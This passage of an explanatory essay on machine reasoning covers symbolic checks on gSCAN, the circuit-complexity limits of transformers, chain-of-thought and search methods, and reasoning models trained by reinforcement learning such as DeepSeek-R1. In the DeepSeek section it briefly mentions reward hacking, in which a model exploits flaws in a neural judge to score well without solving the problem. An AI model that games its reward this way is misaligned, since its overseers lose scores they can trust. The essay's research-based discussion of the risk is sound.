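| Random | Nothing in particular | 57.2 → 74.7 | 69.1 → 84.6 | 88.6 → 95.2 |
| Yellow squares | Commands that call a yellow square yellow | 68.1 → 81.3 | 77.2 → 89.3 | 89.1 → 94.2 |
| Red squares | Red squares as targets | 64.9 → 78.1 | 76.3 → 88.1 | 87.8 → 93.2 |
| Relativity | Calling a size-2 circle "small" | 41.0 → 53.6 | 40.0 → 50.1 | 62.5 → 68.9 |
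| Class inference | Pushing a size-3 square | 68.1 → 76.2 | 78.1 → 87.6 | 89.4 → 96.6 |
| Novel direction | Targets to the south-west | 0.0 → 0.01 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.02 |
| Adverb | All but one example of "cautiously" | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Familiar adverb, new verb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 20.8 → 21.8 | 20.2 → 20.6 | 19.9 → 21.4 |

On five of the eight tests the check helped a good deal, and it helped most when training data were scarce. On the random test, a network with 5,000 examples and the check beat a network with 8,000 examples and no check. The gain there shrank from 17.5 points to 6.6 as the training set grew and the network made fewer mistakes. (The full training set has 367,933 examples according to Ruis and colleagues, so 5,000 is about 1.4 percent of it. Nye and colleagues put it at 2.5 percent.)

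With enough training data, a network could do well on these five tests without the check. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained a general-purpose transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the full training set. It scored above 99 percent on all five tests, but its accuracy dropped sharply on most of them when it was trained on less than about 40 percent of the data. The check seems to have made up for a shortage of examples, which is useful where examples are hard to get.

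The location check is also much less reliable than the family rules, because the network has to predict the location. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt found that, with full training data, the version of the network used here picked the right cell 100 percent of the time on the random test but only 58 percent on the relativity test. When the predicted cell is wrong, the system rejects correct sequences and may accept one that leads to the wrong object.

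On the remaining three tests, the check made almost no difference, for different reasons. In the novel-direction test, the correct answer requires walking west and then south, or the reverse. Ruis and colleagues observed that their networks usually walked all the way in one direction and then failed to turn, even though their attention (a measure of which cells most influence the output) was on the correct cell. The check can't help if none of the sampled sequences is correct. If the correct sequence has a probability of one in a thousand, 50 samples will include it about 5 percent of the time. If its probability is one in a million, they will include it about 0.005 percent of the time.

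The check can miss errors with adverbs because it tests only the agent's final location. To walk cautiously in gSCAN, the agent must look both ways before each step, but an agent that ignores the adverb and walks straight to the target still passes. Qiu and colleagues found that their transformer brought the agent to the right cell for 98 percent of the "cautiously" commands but got none of the action sequences right. For pulling while spinning, the agent reached the right cell 88 percent of the time, but the full sequence was correct only 22 percent of the time. Their network and training set differed from those of Nye and colleagues, but a location check would accept any sequence that ends in the right cell, whichever network produced it.

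An engineer could add a rule for "cautiously", but that would mean writing by hand what the network was supposed to learn from the example. Yang and colleagues later used GPT-3 to translate the command and hand-written logic rules to plan every action, and their system solved all eight tests.

The one-point gains in the last row are too small to interpret. Nye and colleagues give a single figure for each test, without indicating how much it would vary if they retrained the network. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt trained their network five times and reported an uncertainty of about ten points on red squares.

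### Where the method fits

Nye and colleagues recommend their approach for text that has to sound natural while respecting a few critical constraints, such as family relationships in a story or people's schedules in a discussion of a team plan. They expect it to be less useful for poetry, where the constraints are hard to state, and for tasks with many constraints, because someone has to write each one. Parsing may also fail in complicated domains if the parser needs more examples than fit in the prompt.

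Yang and colleagues were harsher about the hand-written code, objecting that each world model serves a single task and that its parts are difficult to reuse or combine. They suggested that this was why the main results of Nye and colleagues concerned consistent writing, with little comparison against other systems on standard benchmarks. The objection has some force, since the code for apples and rooms could not be used for families, and neither program could be used for the grid.

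Nye and colleagues also warn that a strict rule can be harmful if it expresses a cultural assumption rather than a logical truth. For example, one of their own family rules makes a spouse's child one's own child, and another prevents a parent from also being an uncle. Together they exclude the plot of *Hamlet*, in which the prince's uncle has married his mother. A programmer can, however, see which of the two rules is too strict and change it.

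## What can a language model compute before it writes anything down?

Some researchers have argued that neural networks are incapable of deliberate reasoning, though Nye and colleagues did not. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe language models as "a giant pseudo System 1". They argue on engineering grounds that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. Given enough time, a program can confirm every theorem that does follow, but no program can always recognize the ones that don't. There is therefore no upper limit on how long the search may take, whereas a language model spends no longer on a hard theorem than on an easy one of the same length.

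A language model computes each token in the same number of successive stages, and with the same amount of work for a text of a given length, however hard the question is. "Constant time" is a loose description of this, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text.

The example proves that a model that answers immediately must get some logic questions wrong. The same is true of a human logician with an hour to spare, because any procedure with a time limit fails on some of them. Many other problems need only a limited amount of reasoning, and a model may be able to solve some of these in a single pass, meaning one run of the network from the text so far to the next token. In *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, Riedmiller (2025) defends the broader claim that neural networks fundamentally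 match System 1 and need a System 2 component to behave intelligently. Whether that is right depends partly on what a single pass can compute, which complexity theorists have worked out in some detail.

### Wide but shallow

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, represent each token as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the positions up to and including its own, and a small network then transforms the result. The model can process the positions in parallel, but it has to run the layers one after another. A longer text has more positions, but the number of layers stays the same.

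Theorists compare this with circuits made of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the input length n, but no faster than some power of n, and the depth must stay the same for all input lengths.

A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and stacks the circuits, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with a precision proportional to log n bits, where n is the length of the text, which is just enough to number the positions.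 If the precision doesn't grow with n, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates and can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

Neither version describes a real model exactly, because real models use 16- or 32-bit numbers and accept texts only up to a maximum length. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit.

Although its circuits are shallow, TC⁰ also includes adding up a long list of numbers, and multiplying or dividing numbers of any length. Nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n) lies outside TC⁰. So any argument that a transformer can't solve such a problem in one pass because the problem lies outside TC⁰ relies on an unproved conjecture.

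### Five cups

The standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is a shell game. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, imagine a document that lists swaps of five balls and asks where ball 5 ends up. Here is the same game with five cups in a row:

| Swap these positions | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
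| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Cup E, which started in position 5, ends up in position 3. Each swap is easy to track, but a network that handled one swap per layer would run out of layers on a long list of swaps.

A network can work faster by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs into fours, and so on. This works because any two successive rearrangements of the row amount to a single rearrangement. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and twenty are enough for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but it has no upper limit, so no fixed depth is enough for every list.

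Even a cleverer method probably cannot avoid this growth. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with depth proportional to log n and at most two inputs per gate. The mathematician David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed-depth method could track the cups, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class, which most experts doubt but nobody has ruled out. A fixed depth is enough when there are only three cups.

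Trained transformers do use the pairing method. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to track rearrangements and then examined their internal representations. Every model learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements layer by layer. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible rows, and then used pairing to find the right row among the rest. They found no evidence that any model went through the list one rearrangement at a time.

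If each layer could complete one round of pairing, a network with 40 layers could combine about a trillion swaps. Real layers may be less efficient, but when a large model fails after a handful of swaps, limited depth is unlikely to be the reason.

The limit also doesn't apply to all neural networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries an internal state forward, so it can update the row after every swap. In the experiments of Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, a simple recurrent network learned the task with a single layer, whereas transformers with a fixed number of layers did not. They also found that state-space models, which look recurrent, have much the same limits as transformers. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues rewrote the task as computer code that occasionally prints the current state, which is closer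 to the text that language models train on. Some recurrent networks learned this version, but transformers still failed.

### What writing adds

If a transformer writes down the row after every swap, as in the table above, it only has to find the latest row and exchange two letters to produce the next line. Each token still takes one pass through the same layers, but the transformer now writes more tokens for a longer list of swaps, so it does more sequential computation.

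Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of states, including the cups |
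| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. The transformer can't erase old tokens, so it has to reconstruct the tape from this record. It adds up the machine's past movements to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine left.

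*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result using circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can evaluate any circuit of T gates, one gate per step. Once the model writes down a gate's value, that value becomes part of the input, so the model can use it to compute the next gate without an extra layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) credits Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing that a number of steps proportional to n is enough for problems as hard as the one with the cups.

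These constructions are somewhat idealized. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention and slightly change how the network rescales its numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. A polynomial number of steps can still be enormous, so Merrill and Sabharwal expect running a large model that many times would often be impractical.

Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated the objection that a model can write out its reasoning. In a footnote, they reply that step-by-step prompts or training change "the nature of the original prompt/training". This is true, but it limits the constant-time argument to models that answer at once. A language model always reads its own earlier tokens, so the written steps don't need any outside reasoning program. A computer processor also does a limited amount of work in each clock cycle, but it can carry out a long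 calculation over many cycles.

The computational claim therefore seems roughly right about a single pass, if the usual conjectures hold, and wrong about a model that can write as much as it needs. It does not support the architectural claim.

### Computations that training doesn't find

A transformer can express a computation if some choice of weights would make it carry out that computation, though training may never find those weights.

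Dziri, Lu and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this problem in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They tested language models on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. ChatGPT multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 55 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 59 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to near zero on larger problems.

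Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on solutions with every intermediate step written out produced the same pattern. Continuing to train long after the scores had levelled off cost $50,000 without the intermediate steps and $40,000 with them, and didn't help on larger problems either.

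Even wrong answers were often partly right, especially in the first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors, so 347 × 689 ends in 3 because 7 × 9 does. A model can learn such regularities without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen in training instead of applying a general procedure.

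The limits of TC⁰ can't explain these failures, because multiplication is in TC⁰ and GPT-3 also failed when it wrote out the steps. The experiment is better evidence about what models had learned by 2023 than about what transformers can compute. Dziri and colleagues went further and suggested that producing text one token at a time was a fundamental obstacle that step-by-step solutions could not remove.

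Recent models make that suggestion look too strong. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave ten models a version of the cup game in which five people swap rooms. The models could reason in writing, but Lee told them not to run code or use tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each found everyone's final room in all five documents of 1,000 swaps. Five of the other models solved at most one document. Five documents are a small sample, and in one of them everyone ended up where they started, but a model is very unlikely to get the other four right by luck.

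The amount of reasoning also fits the theory. Sonnet typically wrote about 3,100 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300, and 27,700 for 1,000. That is around 30 tokens per swap in each case, as expected if the number of steps has to grow in proportion to the length of the list.

### Measurements of a single pass

Models do much worse when they have to answer without writing anything. Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. The transformers learned the task when they could write out steps, but without steps their accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Worked steps also give a network more information during training, so the researchers trained a control network to predict the same intermediate results without being able to write them down and read them back. It did not learn the task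 well, so the benefit can't have come only from the extra information.

Lee tested existing models on a similar task. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, gave the right state in 296 of 299 cases after one rearrangement, but in only 2 of 299 after two. A much larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, got 3 of 100 two-step cases right, and its usual error was to give the latest rearrangement as the final state. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 right. A table with 14,400 entries (120 × 120) would contain the answer to every possible two-step question, so, as Lee points out, theorems about long inputs don't establish what causes these errors.

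The same difficulty appears with ordinary facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models that almost always gave a person's year of birth correctly when they could look it up directly. Most did little better than guessing when they first had to identify another person without writing that person's name. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. The researchers expect that larger models may do better. Neither these results nor Lee's show how much the strongest current models can do in one pass.

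Tasks that a transformer can express in theory may also defeat it in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealized transformer can follow a variable through any number of updates such as "add 5 to x", where the total wraps around at some maximum like the hours on a clock. Yet small transformers trained on such updates failed on sequences much longer than those in training. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and two other commercial models handled simpler kinds of update well, but on this kind they fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. (The paper treats these as reasoning models, so their scores don't measure a single pass.)

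A model can sometimes compute more in a single pass if it is given extra tokens, even meaningless ones. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted rows of spaces, full stops or other filler just before the model had to answer. This raised the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion weights by up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller gains for larger models. With more than about a thousand filler tokens, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing in almost every case. Filler lets the network compute at more positions in parallel, but it doesn't add layers or record any intermediate result, so the TC⁰ limit still applies.

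## Can a language model deliberate by writing out its reasoning?

A few months after proposing an external checker for neural networks, Maxwell Nye led a second paper, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). It addressed the problem that a transformer uses the same number of layers for a hard sum as for an easy one. Without changing the network's architecture, Nye and colleagues had the model write its working in its own output, on a "scratchpad", before it gave the answer.

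### Scratchpads

A training example for 29 + 57 spells out the method that children learn at school. 9 plus 7 is 16, which gives a 6 and a carry of 1. Then 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 is 8, so the answer is 86. The carry is part of the text, so the model can use it when it adds the next column.

Nye and his co-authors fine-tuned models with up to a billion weights on 100,000 addition problems using numbers of up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned to add with a scratchpad, but even the largest did not learn to add without one. On numbers with nine or ten digits, which were not in the training data, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with a scratchpad did better than smaller ones.

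The researchers also asked a model to predict what a Python program would return. The model used the scratchpad to write down each line in the order the program would execute it, with the current values of the variables. When trained on only 374 programming tasks, it got 5.1 percent of test tasks right with the scratchpad and 10.3 percent when answering directly. The researchers then had a model write about 17,000 more programs, ran them, and used the recorded steps as training data. The scratchpad score rose to 17.3 percent, while the score for direct answers fell to 5.1 percent. Training on still more recorded programs raised the scratchpad score to 26.6 percent.

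To test whether the steps helped only by giving the model more information during training, the researchers took models that had learned to add with a scratchpad and trained them to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never been trained on the steps, so the benefit seems to come from writing out the steps while answering rather than from training on them.

The Python interpreter, an ordinary program, produced the steps that the model learned to imitate. Once it had learned them, the model no longer needed the interpreter, but somebody had to know the right procedure in advance.

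### Chains of thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) skipped this training in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight solved word problems into the prompt, each with its reasoning in everyday English, and asked a new question. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the solved problems gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

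On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, chains of thought more than doubled the scores of the largest versions of GPT and Google's PaLM. The method helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. On single-step problems, the method helped very little or lowered scores.

Wei and colleagues tried three variations to find out why chain-of-thought prompting worked. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens but no intermediate results. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Scores in both cases were about the same as without chain-of-thought prompting. In the third, the model wrote only an equation before its answer, which helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K. So neither the extra tokens nor the reminder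 of relevant knowledge explains the gain. The steps have to contain useful information and come before the answer. This fits the theory, since a model can build on intermediate results it has already written down.

They also read 50 chains that ended in a correct answer and 50 that ended in a wrong one, all written by LaMDA, another Google model. All but two of the correct answers followed from correct reasoning. Of the chains with wrong answers, 46 percent were nearly right, with errors such as a slip in arithmetic or a missing step. The other 54 percent misunderstood the problem or were incoherent. A calculator would have fixed some of the nearly right chains, but probably none of the others.

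*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares the written steps to a notebook. The model still picks each word by a quick process like System 1, but it rereads the problem and its own notes before each one. The comparison doesn't establish whether those notes produce the answer.

### Taking a vote

A chain of thought can go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, therefore sampled 40 chains for each problem, ignored the reasoning, and returned the most common final answer. If aᵢ is the final answer of chain i, the method returns

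a* = the answer a for which the most chains have aᵢ = a

This raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The score of UL2, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent.

Voting works when the incorrect chains reach many different answers, so that the correct answer is the most common. Suppose 40 percent of a model's chains reach the correct answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10 percent. Among 40 chains, the correct answer would get 16 votes on average, and each wrong answer would get at most 4. But voting lowers accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. In the invented example from earlier, a model gives "10 cents" a probability of 0.6 and "5 cents" 0.3. A single sample is right 30 percent of the time, whereas a vote among 40 samples would be right less than 3 percent of the time. So voting can't correct the kind of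 error that the CRT provokes unless writing out the steps has already made it rare.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned higher probability. After adjusting for length, this made almost no difference to accuracy (74.1 percent), because the model assigned most chains about the same probability. Agreement between chains was more useful for picking the correct answer than the model's confidence in any one chain.

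According to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, the gains from voting level off before 100 samples. Voting also needs short answers that can match exactly, so it would not have worked for the stories about apples and rooms, since two stories rarely match word for word.

### Searching through partial solutions

Voting compares finished attempts, but a person stuck on a puzzle will often abandon a bad start before finishing it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single chain of thought keeps no alternatives to go back to. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) likened a model's token-by-token choices to System 1. They added what they called a System 2 planning process, which keeps several partial solutions and can backtrack.

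Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the procedure goes like this:

1. GPT-4 proposes several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. GPT-4 rates each position three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the remaining numbers can still make 24.
3. An ordinary program keeps the five positions with the best ratings and discards the rest.
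4. The cycle repeats for the second step (10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6) and the third (4 × 6 = 24).

For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a different search, which follows the most promising partial solution and goes back a step when GPT-4 rates it as hopeless.

| Method | Success on 100 hard games |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote among 100 chains | 9.0% |
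| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one position | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five positions | 74% |

About 60 percent of the single chains had already failed after the first step, so a model may lose the game within its first three tokens, such as "4 + 9".

The 49 percent is also roughly what generate-and-check would achieve with 100 attempts, since a program can easily test whether an equation makes 24. If each chain had the same 4 percent chance of solving any game, 100 chains would solve about 98 percent of games (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). Evidently some games were fairly easy for GPT-4 and others nearly impossible, much as BART's failures clustered on a few lines of a story. Tree of Thoughts could solve some of the games in which complete attempts almost never worked, because it judged partial solutions.

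GPT-4 produces the ratings itself, so it may eliminate a good start or keep a hopeless one. The game also doesn't require a language model, since there are at most 3,888 ways to carry out the three steps (36 × 18 × 6) and a computer can try them all in an instant. The experiment is evidence that search helps GPT-4, but it doesn't show that using GPT-4 is a sensible way to search. The method is more interesting where no exact test exists, as when Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 draft several plans for a short passage of prose and vote on the best. The main drawback is that exploring many paths takes a lot of computation for each question, as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes.

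### Rewriting the question

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, applied the psychological label "System 2" to a simpler method. The model first rewrites the prompt to remove opinions and irrelevant material, then answers the rewritten prompt. Despite its name, the method doesn't change the network's attention mechanism, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) points out.

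In one of their examples, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then gets 10 more. The problem also mentions that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, included the books in its equation and concluded that Mary had 328 pieces of candy. When it rewrote the problem before answering, it left Max out and got the right answer, 25. On a set of problems with distracting sentences on the same topic, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent.

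Opinions in the prompt also lowered accuracy. Weston and Sukhbaatar took factual questions and added remarks in which the user tentatively suggested or rejected an answer. Llama 2 got 62.8 percent right with the remarks and 82.0 percent without them. Rewriting the prompts raised the score to 80.3 percent, nearly eliminating the loss, but it also removed the benefit of a correct suggestion. If the rewritten prompt omits a fact that matters, the second step can't recover it.

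### Learning from right answers

In all these methods, a person decides beforehand how the model should deliberate, for example how many chains to sample or when to judge a position. In 2021, *Show Your Work* had already suggested rewarding a model for correct answers and letting it learn for itself how to use the scratchpad. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts are scored and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

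OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, which it introduced in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems in that year's AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent, and a vote among 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent. Accuracy improved both with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break up difficult steps, and try another approach when one wasn't working.

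OpenAI kept o1's raw chains of thought hidden and disclosed little about its training. From what OpenAI disclosed, *o1 a technical primer* concludes that o1 searches within its chain of thought, without an explicit search algorithm.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, from a base model without giving it worked solutions. DeepSeek used a template to prompt the model to write its reasoning and then an answer. A program checked the answer by comparing numbers or running code against tests. It gave one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format.

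For each question, the model generates a group of outputs, and the training algorithm compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The result, Aᵢ, is the output's advantage. Suppose the model answers the bat-and-ball question four times, giving the correct answer, 5 cents, once and 10 cents three times. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (If all four outputs follow the format, they get the same format reward, which cancels out.) The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct output has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

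| Correct outputs in the group | Advantage of a correct output | Advantage of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 of 4 | no difference to learn from | no difference to learn from |

Training then makes the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of outputs with a negative advantage less probable. DeepSeek also limited the size of each change and penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy. When only one attempt at a hard question succeeds, that attempt gets the largest boost. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the rewards, so it must sometimes reach a correct answer by chance before it can improve.

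An output's advantage applies to all of its tokens. If the model makes an error, corrects it, and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the whole sequence, including the correction. A model can therefore learn to check its work without anyone labelling a step as a check. However, training reinforces bad reasoning just as much when it happens to lead to the right answer.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent with voting. (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the single-attempt score as 71.0 percent.) Its responses also became steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. *Show Your Work* had proposed a lower reward for longer scratchpads. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length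 to 65,536 tokens late in training, both accuracy and length jumped.

During training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reflections. In DeepSeek's example, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes through the steps again. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where the model reconsiders. Counting these words doesn't prove that the reconsidering fixed anything. The base model's training text presumably included many examples of people changing their minds, so the later training may have strengthened an existing habit rather than created a new one. Still, the model's 62-point rise without any worked solutions suggests that it had learned to make good use of the extra writing.

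In Tree of Thoughts, a program controls when to evaluate a position and when to go back. A reasoning model does both within one continuous text. Sampling never deletes a token, so a mistake stays in the text, but the model can write that it was a mistake and resume from an earlier point.

This counts against the strongest form of the architectural claim, because R1-Zero needs no symbolic module to answer a question. It did need one during training, when exact rules decided which answers were correct. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge answers to reasoning problems because a model can learn to exploit flaws in the judge instead of solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, also had to learn general tasks that have no exact test. DeepSeek used neural judges for these tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700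 steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on thousands of readable examples and gave it an extra reward for keeping to one language. That reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered R1's performance.

These scores are now out of date. OpenAI has retired o1-preview and o1-mini from the service programmers use to access its models, and it lists o1 as deprecated. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was one of the three models that tracked 1,000 room swaps in writing without an error in Lee's 2026 tests.

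### Turning slow reasoning into quick answers

With practice, people can do quickly what they once had to think through, such as finding the way to work. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to train a language model to do the same. They defined System 1 as a model that answers directly, and System 2 as any procedure that generates intermediate text first. This is much looser than the psychological definition, and even generating the row of dots that Wei and colleagues tested would count as System 2.

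Yu and colleagues start with questions that have no answer key. They have the model answer each question several times by a slow procedure, and keep only the questions on which its answers are consistent enough. They then discard the intermediate text and fine-tune the same model to give the final answers directly. All scores in the table are for Llama 2, and those in the fourth row measure agreement with human judges.

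| Task | Slow procedure | Direct answer before | Slow procedure's score | Direct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of some words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Follow a coin through several flips | Rephrase the question first | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer despite a user's opinion | System 2 Attention | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Choose the better of two replies | Judge several criteria separately and combine the scores | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
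| Solve GSM8K problems | Chain of thought | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the letter task, the student did far better than its teacher. The filter explains part of this, because a majority among eight answers is more reliable than a single answer. Without the filter, the score was 87.5 percent. But fine-tuning on the model's own direct answers, filtered in the same way, also raised the score from 30.0 to 69.5 percent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on the task rather than from compressing reasoning.

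The coin task also suits a single pass, because the final side depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and the shallow circuits of TC⁰ can compute that.

Distillation failed completely on GSM8K. Perhaps word problems need more consecutive steps than a single pass allows, or at least more than fine-tuning could fit into one. The training data may also have caused the failure, since only 57 percent of the 7,461 answers were correct. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Yu and colleagues cite slightly earlier work in which other researchers removed the written steps gradually. Their results were much better, but still not as good as those with a written chain of thought.

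Nye and colleagues had also suggested training a neural checker on the symbolic checker's verdicts, which they compared to slow reasoning becoming a habit. Their teacher is a program that applies its rules exactly, although it depends on the parser. Yu and colleagues' teacher is the language model itself. Their filter removes questions on which the model's answers vary but keeps those on which it makes the same mistake every time, so a model that usually answers "10 cents" would train itself to give that wrong answer faster.

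DeepSeek's method lies between the two. An exact program supplies the verdicts, as Nye and colleagues proposed, but DeepSeek uses them to train the network that writes the answers, not a separate checker. Nye and colleagues hoped that a neural checker would learn to catch subtler contradictions than the program that trained it. Such a checker might reject a story in which a vegetarian orders a steak, which the family rules cannot do. But if it wrongly rejected the plot of *Hamlet*, a programmer could no longer find and change the rule responsible.

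## Do language models make the intuitive errors that people make?

Nye and colleagues tested GPT-3 on only three famous puzzles and a few altered versions. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) ran a much larger test in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. They gave ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, 50 new versions of each of the three CRT puzzles. They also tested 455 people, each of whom answered one puzzle of each kind. In one version of the lily-pad puzzle, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full on day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30.

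### From nonsense to temptation to the right answer

Hagendorff and colleagues sorted the answers into correct ones, tempting wrong ones, and all other wrong ones.

| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
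| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

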